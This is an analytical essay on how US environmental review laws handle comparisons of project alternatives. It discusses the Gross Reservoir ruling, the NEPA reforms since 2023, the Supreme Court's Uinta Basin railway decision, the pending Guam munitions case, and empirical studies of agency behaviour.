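The appeals court upheld the method. KUNC's *Denver Water can finish and fill Gross Reservoir, US appeals court rules* (2026) quoted the court's conclusion that the choice of cost methodology was not "arbitrary or capricious". There is a good argument for that result. An agency cannot prepare detailed budgets for dozens of schemes, and a limit of 5.0 is generous if it lets a scheme cost five times as much as the cheapest. An error in the extra costs would matter only for schemes near the limit. The Corps could have checked whether it did by listing the schemes that scored between, say, 5 and 7, and estimating their extra costs separately.

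The dam's cost also grew. The final study estimated it at $148.7 million, although Denver Water had given another federal agency a figure of about $380 million, and the actual cost was at least $600 million. Inflation and delay caused some of the growth and would have raised the cost of the alternatives too. But an estimate of about a quarter of the actual cost was a poor basis for rejecting alternatives as too expensive.

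### Whether there will be water to store

A larger dam is a practicable source of water only if there is water to store behind it. In its final study, the Corps acknowledged that Colorado had warmed by about 2 degrees Fahrenheit in 30 years and that snow would melt earlier. In Colorado, holders of older water rights take their share first, so an earlier melt could reduce the number of days Denver Water was allowed to divert water. The Corps discussed these effects but did not quantify them, saying there was no generally accepted way to turn rising temperatures into changes in river flow. Commenters sent in peer-reviewed methods, most of which predicted that flows would fall by at least 15 to 30 percent.

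Arguello held that the Corps had to examine at least one scenario in which the reservoir failed to fill before it could "clearly" show that the dam was the least damaging practicable option. The appeals court found that the Corps had evaluated the models and explained why it thought them unreliable, and that it was entitled to that judgement. The judges cited a study that found "no consistent trends in annual precipitation" in the Colorado River Basin over 100 years.

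That finding answers only part of the objection. Warmer air can reduce a river's flow even if rain and snow don't decrease, because more water evaporates or goes into plants. Uncertainty about models is also a reason to calculate a range. The Corps could have calculated the reservoir's yield with flows unchanged, 15 percent lower and 30 percent lower, without claiming to know which was right.

The effect of a drier climate on the comparison between options is harder to judge. Denver Water said it would divert water only in wet years (Inside Climate News, *Can a dam expansion hold back climate considerations on the Colorado River?*, 2026), so a drop in the average flow might reduce its supply by less than one would expect. A drier climate would also hurt other options that draw on the same rivers, but it would favor options that do not, such as saving water. The Corps had mostly screened out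 the options that do not draw on those rivers.

The government's lawyer had also made a broader argument to the appeals judges, that considering how climate change might affect a project goes beyond the wetlands guidelines, the practicability test and NEPA. If the court had agreed, an agency could ignore whether a dam's reservoir would fill. The judges found that the Corps had considered the effects of climate change, so they could uphold the permit without accepting that argument.

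### Who has to be convinced

Both courts applied the same guidelines, under which a permit needs a clear demonstration that no better practicable option exists. Arguello asked whether the record made this clear to her, while the appeals judges asked whether the Corps could reasonably have been satisfied. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the appeals judges reviewed both claims under the deferential "arbitrary-and-capricious" standard, which "carries even more deference" under NEPA.

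The Corps had barely described nineteen options, and under Arguello's approach that counted against the permit. An applicant would then have good reason to investigate the options it wanted to drop. If a court instead defers to the Corps on the project's purpose, those nineteen options never count as practicable, and the Corps does not need to say anything more about them.

With its expertise, the EPA was better placed than any judge to question the Corps's reading of the guidelines, and it did so from 2003 onwards. The Corps answered its comments largely by repeating Denver Water's account of its needs. The EPA can veto a Corps permit but rarely does, and it did not veto this one. On the Carmel River, by contrast, the district widened its range of options after an official with authority over its work told it to.

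### What changes when the outcome depends on the comparison

| | NEPA | Section 4(f) | Wetlands rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a less harmful option qualifies | The agency may reject it and give a reason | The secretary may not approve the use of the park | The Corps may not issue the permit |
| What can disqualify an option | It is infeasible or does not meet the purpose | Unsound engineering, extraordinary cost or disruption, other unusual problems | It is unavailable, or fails on cost, technology or logistics in light of the purpose |
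| What it protects | The environment in general | Parks, refuges and historic sites | Streams and wetlands |

Volpe could not approve a road through Overton Park just by disclosing the damage, as the Forest Service could have done with the deer at Sandy Butte. He had to show that the other routes had exceptional problems, and he ultimately could not. Under a law like this, comparing alternatives can block a project, which helps to explain why the Colorado groups spent years arguing about the meaning of "basic" and "overall".

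A rule of this kind protects only the resources it covers. At Gross Reservoir, construction would affect 2.24 acres of wetlands and 3.54 acres of other waters, while the larger lake would flood about 400 acres of mostly forested land and destroy more than 500,000 trees. The wetlands rule applied because the project would place fill in the creek. An option that spared the creek but flooded more forest might have done better under the rule, unless the Corps found the loss of forest significant enough to disqualify that option.

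The Memphis test was harder to evade than the Colorado one because Marshall did not define "prudent" by what the highway department wanted, and he ruled out ordinary cost as a reason for rejecting an alternative. The wetlands guidelines, by contrast, tell the Corps to consider cost and to judge practicability in light of the project's purposes. The rules differ because Marshall's applies to a limited number of places that Congress singled out, while wetlands are found on farms, building sites and along rivers all over the country. If only extraordinary cost excused an applicant, a small landowner might have to buy a far more expensive plot to save a fraction of an acre of marsh.

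Enforcing the law strictly also harms some people. Denver Water's customers would have paid for a dam they could not fill if Arguello's order had stood, and Memphis lost neighbourhoods to a road that was never built. In both cases, the damage was much greater because officials started work before the courts had finished checking the alternatives. A rule that can forbid the preferred option does the most good and the least harm when someone other than the applicant applies it before demolition or construction begins.

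## The Uinta Basin Railway and the weakening of review since 2023

Most federal projects do not cross a park or fill a wetland, so NEPA is often the main law requiring a comparison of alternatives. Since 2023, Congress, the White House and the Supreme Court have changed how that comparison works. Agencies have less time and fewer pages for it, project sponsors may write it, fewer government-wide rules govern it, and courts review it less closely.

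### Two years and 150 pages

In the 2023 amendments, Congress limited an EIS to 150 pages, or 300 if the proposal is extraordinarily complex, and an EA to 75. It gave agencies two years to finish an EIS and one year to finish an EA. An agency can extend a deadline after consulting the applicant, and a project sponsor can go to court if the agency misses one.

Wedeking (2025), writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, points out that CEQ's old rules had already asked for the same 150 and 300 pages. In Wedeking's account, agencies kept exceeding those limits because courts often found that some aspect of a project needed more detail. Congress made the limits binding but did not count citations or appendices, so an agency can keep its detail by moving it into an appendix.

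A page limit puts the most pressure on the options the agency does not want. Suppose an agency has 60 pages for comparing effects and needs 30 of them to defend its own plan. It could give five other options six pages each, or two other options 15 pages each. Dropping options becomes the easiest way to make the analysis of the remaining ones look thorough. That could be an improvement if the agency drops options nobody would choose, but the agency decides which ones to drop.

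The two-year period starts, at the latest, when the agency publishes its notice of intent, but a company can spend years on its plan before then. An option that a resident suggests during scoping starts as a sentence in a letter, and engineers have to develop it to a comparable standard before the deadline. The deadline also leaves less time to add options late. On the Carmel River, the regional official asked for other kinds of option more than three years after the study began, when a two-year limit would already have expired. The district might have looked at levees and zoning sooner, though, if it had known that time was short.

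Congress also told agencies to let sponsors write the documents under supervision. In the Toledo case, the court had faulted the FAA because the Port Authority chose the consultant. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025), a Harvard Law School analysis, reports that CEQ guidance of February 2025 urged agencies to prioritize documents that sponsors prepare. A sponsor knows its own costs and engineering, so it may describe its plan more accurately than an agency could. But it has no reason to search for a better option, and officials checking a finished document can spot an error more easily than a missing option.

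In 2025 Congress entitled project sponsors to an EIS within a year if they pay 125 percent of its expected cost. The House had passed a version that barred court challenges to studies that sponsors had paid for, but a Senate committee removed that provision.

### The end of the common rules

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the order under which CEQ had issued its rules. CEQ then withdrew all of them, through an interim rule published on 25 February 2025 and a final rule in January 2026. The rules were already in doubt because a D.C. Circuit panel had concluded in *Marin Audubon Society v. FAA* (2024) that CEQ never had the power to issue them. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) notes that Congress could settle the question by giving CEQ that power explicitly.

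Agencies must still consider a reasonable range of alternatives and the option of no action, because Congress wrote these duties into the Act. The main instructions removed were to show how they screened alternatives, name the environmentally preferable option and publish a draft. An agency whose own procedures omit these steps could present three feasible options without revealing that it started with ten. A judge may still ask for an explanation, but only if an objector discovers the omission and sues.

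CEQ told agencies to rewrite their procedures within a year, using its 2020 rules as a model. An agency that follows those rules closely could again require reasonable alternatives to meet the applicant's goals, which would make a purpose like the one in the Toledo case easier to defend.

By June 2026 more than 60 agencies had rewritten their procedures or were doing so, according to the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms*, a press release. The Agriculture and Interior departments had finished. Three agencies show how differently the changes can affect alternatives:

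- The Interior Department's emergency procedure for energy projects allows 28 days for an EIS. In that time staff can write up options for which they already have data, but they can hardly survey a new site. The department approved the Bull Mountains mine expansion under this procedure. It has also moved much of its general procedure out of binding regulations and into a handbook.
- The Energy Department created a categorical exclusion for advanced nuclear reactors. When it approves a reactor that fits, it normally has to compare nothing. Objectors to the Midland reactors spent years arguing that officials should have considered energy conservation, and under an exclusion that argument would have no document to attach to.
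- FERC, the pipeline regulator, changed one of its own requirements for environmental analysis and cited the Supreme Court's ruling on the Utah railway, as Waters (2026), in *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*, reports.

The categorical exclusions probably matter most. The White House says agencies have adopted 195 of them since January 2025, and calls its policy a "Categorical Exclusions-First Approach". Many cover small jobs for which comparing alternatives would waste time. But a project that fits one has no alternatives chapter, so rules about the quality of that chapter don't affect it.

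The loss of binding rules also weakens lawsuits over the studies agencies do write. Carlton Fields' *NEPA Are New Developments Actually Speeding Federal Permit Reviews* (2025), a law firm's review, found 17 lower-court rulings on the merits between the railway decision and 6 August 2025. Plaintiffs cited CEQ or agency regulations in all 17 cases and won three. Agency staff can ignore guidance documents, so future plaintiffs will have fewer binding rules to cite.

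### A railway for waxy oil

In 2020 a coalition of seven Utah counties asked the Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, for permission to build 88 miles of track. The Uinta Basin produces a waxy crude oil, and trucks carry it out over mountain roads because no railway reaches the basin. The new line would connect the basin to the national rail network, so trains could take the oil to refineries in Louisiana and Texas.

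The Board held six public meetings and received more than 1,900 comments. Its EIS and technical reports, finished in August 2021, came to more than 3,600 pages. The Board examined in detail how building and running the line would affect wetlands, land use and recreation. It acknowledged that the railway would lead to more drilling and refining, but said much less about the harm these would cause. It regulated neither activity, and it could not predict which refineries would get the oil. In December 2021 it approved the line, finding that the economic and transport benefits outweighed the environmental harm.

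Eagle County, Colorado, and several environmental groups sued. In August 2023 the D.C. Circuit set aside parts of the EIS and of the approval. The judges reasoned that the Board had to study the foreseeable effects of the oil, because expanding oil production was the railway's "undisputed purpose" and the Board could refuse a railway whose environmental harm outweighed its benefits.

On 29 May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling 8–0, with Justice Neil Gorsuch not taking part. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for five justices that NEPA covers the effects of "the project at hand". The agency may leave out the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, even if the project under review makes them likely and their effects are foreseeable. Judges must accept the agency's decision about which effects to include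 if it is reasonable.

### What deference does to the alternatives

No one in the railway case had challenged the alternatives before the Supreme Court, but Kavanaugh included "feasible alternatives" among the matters on which an agency makes "fact-dependent, context-specific, and policy-laden choices" about how widely and deeply to look. He wrote that courts should not "micromanage" those choices if they fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness". Lower courts could have treated this passage as a side remark, since alternatives were not in dispute, but they have generally applied it.

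He also described the EIS as only one input into a decision, so a flaw in it does not automatically cancel the project's approval. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, an article in the Cato Supreme Court Review, Schiff and Yates (2025) read this to mean that a challenger must show the agency might actually change its mind if it corrected the study. That is hard to show when the complaint is a missing alternative, because the best evidence that an option would have changed an official's mind is a proper study of that option, which the agency did not do. Objectors can sometimes make up for the missing study with a simple fact, such as the pipeline seven miles from the water plant in Marion, Illinois.

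The ruling on separate projects affects the alternatives too, though less directly. The figures in this table are invented.

| Option | Harm along the line | Harm from the extra oil | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Route B | 14 | 100 | 114 |
| No railway | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agency counts only the harm along the line, it still ranks the two routes correctly, because both carry the same oil. But the difference in harm between building the railway and doing nothing falls from 110 to 10. A smaller railway that carried less oil would also look no better than a full-sized one with the same track.

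The D.C. Circuit had noticed an imbalance here. An agency can reject an option because it would not move enough oil, since moving oil is the purpose, and then leave out the consequences of that oil when it counts the harm. Kavanaugh answered that other agencies would study the drilling and refining projects when someone proposed them. Kranz and Perls object that he offered no evidence for this, and that many of those projects may qualify for exemptions. The railway would also exist by then, and as with the logging road in the Makah ruling, the money already spent on track would make the drilling look cheaper than it did at the start.

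Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but would have decided the case on *Public Citizen* alone. Under that decision, which concerned Mexican trucks, an agency need only study effects it could lawfully act on. Congress had told the Board to presume in favour of new railways, and a railway must carry freight for anyone who pays. The Board therefore could not have refused the line because of the oil's environmental effects.

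Her approach would give judges more to check, because they would decide for themselves what an agency has the power to refuse and defer to the agency only on whether an effect is too remote. An agency with wide powers, such as the BLM when it leases public coal, would probably have to consider more effects under her test than under Kavanaugh's.

Objectors may still be able to use *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Court told judges to interpret statutes themselves, without deferring to agencies. The meaning of "a reasonable range of alternatives" is arguably a question of interpretation, while the choice of options for a particular dam is a matter of judgement. If an agency studies only its own plan and the option of taking no action, a complaint could fall into either category, depending on how the objectors frame it. However, in Bloomberg Government's *Environmentalists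 Push Reluctant Courts to Probe Permit Reviews*, the environmental lawyer Seth Jaffe took the view that *Loper Bright* left room for deference on highly technical decisions such as NEPA reviews.

### What the appeals courts did next

The most useful count for 2025 is in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, a paper by Danko, Hernandez and Wagner for the National Association of Environmental Professionals. It lists 13 appellate rulings after *Seven County* and gives agencies a success rate of 92 percent. The statistics exclude one ruling, about a land exchange, that contained no majority ruling on NEPA. Agencies won eleven of the remaining twelve outright and one in part, which is consistent with the 92 percent figure.

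Subtracting those from their figures for the whole year gives a comparison with the months before.

| Appellate rulings in 2025 | Counted | Agency won | Mixed | Agency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before *Seven County* | 19 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| After *Seven County* | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0 |

If the decision had made no difference, agencies would still have done this well in the later group about one time in twenty. The comparison is rough because the paper's department totals do not quite add up to its overall figures. The mix of cases also changed. FERC won all eight of its cases that year, and FERC cases made up a third of the later group but only about a fifth of the earlier one.

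The change is much harder to see in rulings on alternatives. Danko and colleagues found nine challenges to the range or treatment of alternatives in 2025. Agencies won all three decided before *Seven County* and five of the six decided after it. The exception was the ruling on the Willow oil project.

One of the three earlier cases concerned a plan to thin and log a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service studied only its plan and no action in depth, and briefly discussed eleven options it had rejected. Opponents wanted it to consider letting the forest recover by itself. The Ninth Circuit held that they had not described this option in enough detail to require the agency to study it, much as the Supreme Court had ruled in *Vermont Yankee*. The court thus accepted a two-option study weeks before Kavanaugh told judges to be more deferential. The Supreme Court's new ruling mostly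 confirmed the leeway agencies already had on alternatives, and made larger changes to the effects they must consider.

Results since then have been similar. Danko (2026) reported in a set of conference slides, *Recent U.S. Case Law*, that agencies had won every appellate case so far that year. Turner's *The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals Got It Right for A Change*, which welcomed the ruling, reports that on 25 August the D.C. Circuit unanimously rejected eleven claims against FERC's approval of a gas export terminal in Louisiana. The judges repeated a line from an earlier pipeline case, that "the era of searching NEPA review is over".

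Agencies have done worse in court when they wrote no study at all. In January 2026 the immigration authorities bought an 825,620-square-foot warehouse in Williamsport, Maryland, for $102.2 million to turn into a detention centre, and claimed categorical exclusions. National Law Review's *NEPA in the News* (2026) reported that a federal judge temporarily halted the conversion in March because they had prepared neither an EIS nor an EA. Judge Reyes reasoned similarly about the East Potomac golf course. These are trial-court orders, and appeals courts may not agree. For now, an agency that wants to avoid such orders may be better off writing a thin EA with two options than claiming an exclusion for a large project.

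### Delay, paperwork and who checks

Reformers say lawsuits have made studies worse as well as slower. Schiff and Yates, who work for the Pacific Legal Foundation, use the term "defensive NEPA" for agencies' habit of covering every imaginable issue in case someone sues. Kavanaugh accepted much of this account and wrote of "litigation-averse agencies" producing ever longer statements. According to *Will NEPA Reform Actually Work This Time* (2026), some projects have waited 15 years or more for an EIS, and a trial court lawsuit usually adds at least another year.

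Schiff and Yates go further and endorse a judge's claim that environmental lawsuits explain the fall in construction productivity since 1970. One statute is unlikely to explain the decline, because so much else in the building industry has changed since then.

The complaint about defensive paperwork is persuasive when applied to alternatives. If a judge is likely to ask why an agency ignored an option, the agency is safer listing many options and writing a paragraph on why it rejected each unwanted one. That protects the agency but doesn't help the official who signs the decision. If staff had less to fear from judges, they could study three serious options properly.

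Agencies could also study no alternatives. Lazarus (2025), in *Repealing Environmental Laws Magna Carta*, argues that the justices have eroded NEPA's requirements and that their reasoning could unravel environmental law more widely. NEPA is especially vulnerable to this erosion because it contains no penalties and the agency that proposes a project usually runs the study. If judges stop scrutinizing these studies closely, someone inside government has to do it.

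An official on the Carmel River asked for a wider list of alternatives without any lawsuit, but he could cite binding planning rules. Those rules and CEQ's are now gone, so superiors who want a wider comparison have fewer rules to cite.

There is little evidence yet that the changes have sped up building. Kranz and Perls warned in 2025 that shorter reviews with less public comment might provoke more lawsuits and other opposition. Goldberg (2026) reported in *Seven County's Legacy Still Unwritten A Year Later* that the ruling's effect on new projects was still untested because businesses had been cautious.

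### The permitting law and the Guam case

Congress has since gone further than the Court. Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* reports that in October 2026 senators were considering permitting legislation that would send more lawsuits straight to the appeals courts, though lawyers doubted that this alone would speed things up much. Press accounts say the December permitting law bans cancelling permits. If they are right, Kavanaugh's advice about when to cancel an approval will matter much less.

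The Supreme Court still has to decide whether some federal actions are exempt from NEPA's requirement to compare alternatives. Since 1982 the Air Force has destroyed old munitions by burning or detonating them in the open on Tarague Beach in northern Guam. The site lies above the aquifer that supplies 80 percent of the island's drinking water, and endangered sea turtles nest there. The Air Force must renew its hazardous-waste permit with Guam's environmental agency every three years. It applied for renewal in May 2021 without any review under NEPA.

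A local group, now called Prutehi Guåhan, sued because it wanted the Air Force to compare other places and methods. The waste law does not require an applicant to analyse other sites. In 2018 the National Academies of Sciences had confirmed that viable, less polluting alternatives to open detonation existed, according to Truthout's *SCOTUS Case on Munitions in Guam Could Set Precedent for Indigenous Rights*.

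The trial judge dismissed the case, and in 2025 the Ninth Circuit revived it by two votes to one. Mondaq's *Supreme Court To Decide Case That Could Redefine Boundaries* sets out the government's two arguments on appeal. The first is that a permit application only starts a process, so there is no final decision for a court to review. The second is that the waste law's own procedures take the place of NEPA's. The Ninth Circuit majority thought that the Air Force had already decided when it applied, because any permit would rest on the disposal plan in the application. Judge Lawrence VanDyke, who dissented, saw the application as a routine step in a plan the Air Force had followed for decades.

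The Supreme Court heard the case on 7 October 2026 and should rule by the summer of 2027. *Justices Wary Of Prolonging Guam Ammo Disposal Suit* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that the justices seemed wary of holding that the group could not sue while the application was pending. The group's lawyer, David Henkin, told Hawaii Public Radio (*Guam’s battle over beach detonations goes to the Supreme Court*, 2026) that many justices were concerned that, on the government's view, no court would ever review the Air Force's failure to comply.

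The government could still win on its other argument. The court would then have heard the group's case, but the Air Force could renew its permit every three years under a law that does not require it to compare the beach with other sites.

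## What studies of many reviews found

The disputes over Guam's beach, Denver's dam and Toledo's airport are a poor guide to ordinary reviews, because people sue mostly over reviews they object to. To learn whether agencies usually compare real options, researchers have to look at many reviews, including uncontested ones. In their article on the New Melones dam, Randolph and Ortolano wrote that agencies in the 1970s were producing more environmental impact statements, and probably better ones, but that it was unclear whether the statements changed what the agencies decided.

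### Water projects in the 1970s

Many early environmental impact statements were too short to compare alternatives in much depth. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, note that state highway departments drafted 423 statements between June and August 1971. Most had fewer than 15 pages, and only six had more than 85.

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined six statements from this period at the request of a House subcommittee. The subcommittee's staff helped choose one important project from each of six agencies, and the auditors read the files and interviewed officials. They found that the agencies were "definitely concerned" about environmental effects but had not adequately considered alternatives. The housing department's statement on Riverton, a proposed new town in New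 York State, did not discuss building the town anywhere else. The department had also decided, before finishing the statement, to offer the developer a financial guarantee. Six hand-picked statements are not enough to estimate a failure rate, but agencies had good reason to be careful with projects this significant.

*Agency Responses to NEPA* (Andrews 1985), a reprint of a paper from the mid-1970s, covers a much larger sample. It compares the Army Corps of Engineers with the Soil Conservation Service, an Agriculture Department agency that helped farmers protect their land and also built small dams and lined stream channels. Each had a backlog of 1,000 to 1,200 projects when NEPA took effect. By the end of 1971, the Corps had written 435 impact statements and the Service had written 87.

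In October 1971 Andrews sent a questionnaire to every Corps district engineer and every state head of the Service. Between 75 and 90 percent answered, depending on the question. Corps officials reported that NEPA had made a substantive difference to about 6 percent of their authorised projects, but more than 60 percent of those were only postponed. The Service's officials also reported about 6 percent, two-thirds of which were postponed. By these reports, each agency had cancelled or significantly changed roughly 2 percent of its projects because of NEPA.

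These figures probably understate what NEPA could do. Officials answered less than two years after the Act took effect, and engineers had planned most of the projects before it did. Some of the postponed projects may have changed later. The figures also depend on officials' own judgement of what had influenced them.

Andrews found that nearly all the affected Corps projects were in districts that someone had sued under NEPA, although officials attributed few of the changes to court rulings. He suggested that lawsuits had indirect benefits well beyond the projects in dispute. That is plausible, since engineers who have seen a colleague lose in court may take more care. But districts with unpopular projects would attract more lawsuits and might have had to change their plans anyway. Comparing the two agencies also raises doubt about the effect of lawsuits. Opponents sued the Corps six times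 in the Act's first eight months, while the Service faced its first NEPA suit only in late 1971, yet officials in both reported about the same share of affected projects. Wildlife agencies were pressing the Service hard over its stream channels, however, and that pressure may have had a similar effect.

Andrews thought NEPA's effect on whole programmes probably mattered more than its effect on single projects. Between 1972 and 1974, for example, the Corps proposed buying flood-plain land in three places instead of building anything, and Congress approved. The Corps district on the Carmel River had barely developed this kind of option. Andrews credited NEPA with only part of the change, because the Corps also expected city voters to turn against its traditional flood-control works.

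Hill and Ortolano (1976), in *Effects of NEPA's Review and comment process on water resources planning*, surveyed planners in the same two agencies. Their 1978 article in the Natural Resources Journal, *NEPA's Effect on the Consideration of Alternatives*, examined whether the alternatives were real options. Adelman and Glicksman (2017), in *Presidential Politics and Judicial Review*, cite it as finding that the duty to consider alternatives had "only a cosmetic effect" on the two agencies' water projects. Both agencies built dams and channels, and the finding covers the Act's first eight years, when many of their projects predated the Act, so it is weak evidence about a forest plan or a pipeline today.

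The result is still striking because the Corps was supposed to be good at this. The CEQ testified in 1974 that the Corps wrote the best impact statements in the government. By then, under the Corps's guidelines, planners were supposed to develop alternatives "weighted toward environmental protection" and involve the public throughout.

According to a history pamphlet by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, an investigation of 200 studies found that about one-third of the final alternatives had changed significantly during the study to reduce environmental harm. That is more than five times the share in Andrews's survey, but the two figures measure different things. Andrews asked about projects that Congress had already authorised, while the pamphlet describes plans still being developed, which are easier to change. Adding a fish hatchery to a dam would also count as a significant change, even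 if the planners had never seriously considered anything except a dam. The duty could therefore have improved the design of the option the Corps preferred, as on the Carmel River, while having little effect on which option it chose.

In 1978 the GAO reported on how the Bureau of Reclamation, which builds dams in the western states, was applying the 1973 rule that called for an environmental plan alongside the economic one. The auditors found that the Bureau's reports, particularly the older ones, gave too little information on alternatives. The rule may have helped if newer reports were better, but planners could comply by naming an environmental plan without developing it enough for anyone to choose it.

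### How options disappear inside an agency

Steinemann (2001), in *Improving alternatives for environmental impact assessment*, argues that alternatives often reflect narrow project objectives, an agency's own agenda and a preference for the proposed action. Agencies can overlook environmentally better options, or informally eliminate them, before the formal analysis. The public often joins too late to influence the options much.

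The informal step matters because nobody outside can check it. When the Corps cut 303 options to five at Gross Reservoir, it recorded its screening criteria, and opponents spent years attacking them. If an engineer says in a meeting that a site will never work, and nobody writes it down, commenters have nothing to dispute. It is also hard to say how common this is, because researchers who read only published statements will not find the missing options.

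Serge Taylor's *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) examined the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. Mandelker, in the 2010 law review article *The National Environmental Policy Act*, calls it the most careful and comprehensive study of NEPA's influence on agencies and reports that it found a moderately positive effect. Taylor attributed the differences in results mainly to the position of the environmental analysts. An agency was more likely to change its decisions if its analysts had some independence and influence, and if outside pressure reinforced pressure from within.

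In Taylor's account, a good analyst without influence achieves little, like the Carmel River coordinator whose suggestions the study manager dismissed. An outside critic without an ally in the agency may also get only a polite reply. Together they can do more, because the analyst can turn the critic's complaint into a workable design, and the critic gives managers a reason to listen to the analyst. However, this explanation may not hold for an agency that few outsiders watch, because both agencies Taylor studied attract a lot of opposition. Adelman and Glicksman found that both were among the five agencies that faced two-thirds of NEPA lawsuits in the 2000s and early 2010s.

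In *Exploring National Environmental Policy Act Processes Across Federal Land Management Agencies* (2009), Stern and Mortimer tried to find out what staff thought the process was for. They interviewed 25 people about ten reviews at the Forest Service, the National Park Service, the BLM and the Corps. Some staff saw the environmental review and the decision as the same thing, while others saw them as entirely separate. There was little agreement on how best to do a review, even within an agency.

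Stern and Mortimer do not claim that their interviewees were representative, but even a small sample can reveal a disagreement, and this one bears on whether the options are real. A team leader who thinks the decision is made elsewhere has little reason to develop an unwelcome option, because the aim becomes writing a document that will survive a lawsuit. Stern and Mortimer also cite earlier case studies with mixed results. In one, the process led directly to a change in Forest Service policy, while a similar process had virtually no effect on a similar policy at the BLM. Another found that public comments made the Forest Service work harder to explain its decisions but had little effect on the decisions.

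### Reviews that changed or stopped a project

The Environmental Law Institute's *NEPA Success Stories* (2010), produced with two conservation organisations, collects thirteen cases in which the authors think the process worked well. Its foreword and introduction describe several others.

One was the Tocks Island dam, which the Corps wanted to build across the Delaware River, creating a lake 37 miles long. In April 1971 the CEQ returned the Corps's impact statement because it had not dealt adequately with farm waste from four states, which would have polluted the lake with nutrients. The Corps replied that the states would handle the waste. Eventually the Corps withdrew the project, and Congress removed the funding. Russell Train tells this story in the foreword and gives the review much of the credit, but he was the CEQ's chairman at the time, and large dam projects also fail for other reasons,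 as the one planned for the Carmel River did.

Train's other example is the Cross-Florida Barge Canal. Construction began in 1964, and President Nixon stopped it in January 1971 on the CEQ's advice. Train concedes that the canal did not technically go through the impact statement process. The case shows how much a president can do with an environmental analysis. The CEQ also had White House support in the Tocks Island dispute.

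The Chesapeake Bay oyster case gives clearer evidence that the procedure itself mattered. In 2009 the Corps, helped by several state agencies, published a 1,500-page draft on introducing a non-native oyster to the bay. A retired test pilot worked through its tables and models and found mathematical errors that understated the risk of some alternatives by several orders of magnitude. The agency corrected the final version and decided that the risk was too great to go ahead. The options were already on the list, and he could show that the comparison between them was wrong only because the agency had published a draft.

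At Los Alamos, New Mexico, another federal agency persuaded the agency in charge to consider the risk of a wildfire, which it had left out of its analysis, and such a fire happened soon afterwards. The institute also reports that agencies have adopted all or part of alternatives that towns, tribes and individuals proposed, on matters including roads and pesticides.

These cases were chosen as successes, so they show that a review can change a decision but not how often it does. The institute also defines success loosely. It counts an Army National Guard building whose plan and review were both sound from the start, so the process may have had little to correct. In the oyster, wildfire and Tocks Island cases, the change came from someone outside the agency that wrote the study, which fits Taylor's explanation.

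### What court results say about the options

Court rulings give an outside opinion on whether an agency's list of alternatives was adequate. *A review of recent NEPA alternatives analysis case law* (2006), a study from Humboldt State University in California, covers federal appeals court decisions on alternatives from 1996 to 2005. Agencies won 30 of the 37 cases. The most common complaint was that the agency had left out reasonable alternatives, and the next most common was that it had written its statement of purpose and need improperly.

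So challengers won about seven appeals on alternatives nationwide in ten years, long before the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on the Utah railway. The study concludes that the rules on alternatives hardly needed rewriting. That follows if the question is whether agencies can defend themselves in court. The court results are much weaker evidence that the options were real, because an agency can win after considering only its plan and doing nothing, as the Federal Aviation Administration did over Toledo.

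Results in court also depend on the judge and the president in office. Adelman and Glicksman studied NEPA cases under Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama. The table shows how often plaintiffs won in the district courts.

| Judge appointed by | Under Bush | Under Obama |
|---|---|---|
| A Democratic president | 48% | 24% |
| A Republican president | 31% | 14% |

Agencies may have written better studies under Obama, or opponents may have brought weaker cases. Judges may also have been more willing to trust an administration that seemed to care about the environment. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the figures, so it is risky to use an agency's record in court as a measure of how seriously it considered alternatives.

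### How rarely anyone sues

Most reviews never reach a judge. Adelman and Glicksman give the number of new district court cases for each level of review, and the CEQ's rough estimates of how many reviews agencies do. The last column divides one by the other.

| Type of review | Reviews a year | New cases a year | Rough share that leads to a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion | Hundreds of thousands | Fewer than 15 | Less than 1 in 10,000 |
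| Environmental assessment | Tens of thousands | Fewer than 60 | Less than 1 in 300 |
| Environmental impact statement | Hundreds | About 60 | Between 1 in 5 and 1 in 10, if agencies finish 300 to 600 |

Large projects face much more litigation. Bennon and Wilson studied 355 transport and energy projects for which agencies completed an impact statement between 2010 and 2018. Before construction, 28 percent of the projects faced a lawsuit, and 89 percent of those lawsuits included a NEPA claim, so about a quarter of all the projects faced a NEPA claim. Lawsuits challenged nearly two-thirds of solar projects, 50 percent of pipelines, 38 percent of wind farms and 31 percent of transmission lines. Fewer than half of the projects were built and operating when the study ended, although lawsuits were only one possible cause.

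People on opposite sides of the permitting debate can both cite accurate numbers, because lawsuits are very rare across all reviews but common enough among solar projects that developers expect them.

Lawsuits are a very uneven check on whether agencies consider alternatives. Publicly funded transport projects faced fewer lawsuits than privately financed energy projects, and this is unlikely to be simply because highway departments were better at considering other routes. Opponents sue when they have money, lawyers and a reason to care about the place. An environmental assessment with two options will almost certainly avoid a lawsuit, especially if nobody lives nearby.

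### Effects that leave no trace

All of this evidence comes from projects that got far enough to have a study, a lawsuit or an official who remembered them. But an agency that expects an awkward review may drop a bad plan before anyone hears of it. Stern and Mortimer point out that measuring NEPA's influence requires "a high degree of speculation" about what officials would have decided without it.

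Suppose an agency's staff think of 100 damaging plans. They drop or redesign a share *d* early because they expect scrutiny, and a share *v* of the rest change during the study. The review has then improved a share *d* + (1 − *d*) × *v* of the plans, but a researcher who reads the studies sees only *v*. The figures below are invented.

| | Staff expect no scrutiny | Staff expect scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
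| Damaging plans at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Dropped or redesigned early | 0 | 40 |
| Reach a study | 100 | 60 |
| Change during the study | 10 | 6 |
| Share the researcher sees changing | 10% | 10% |
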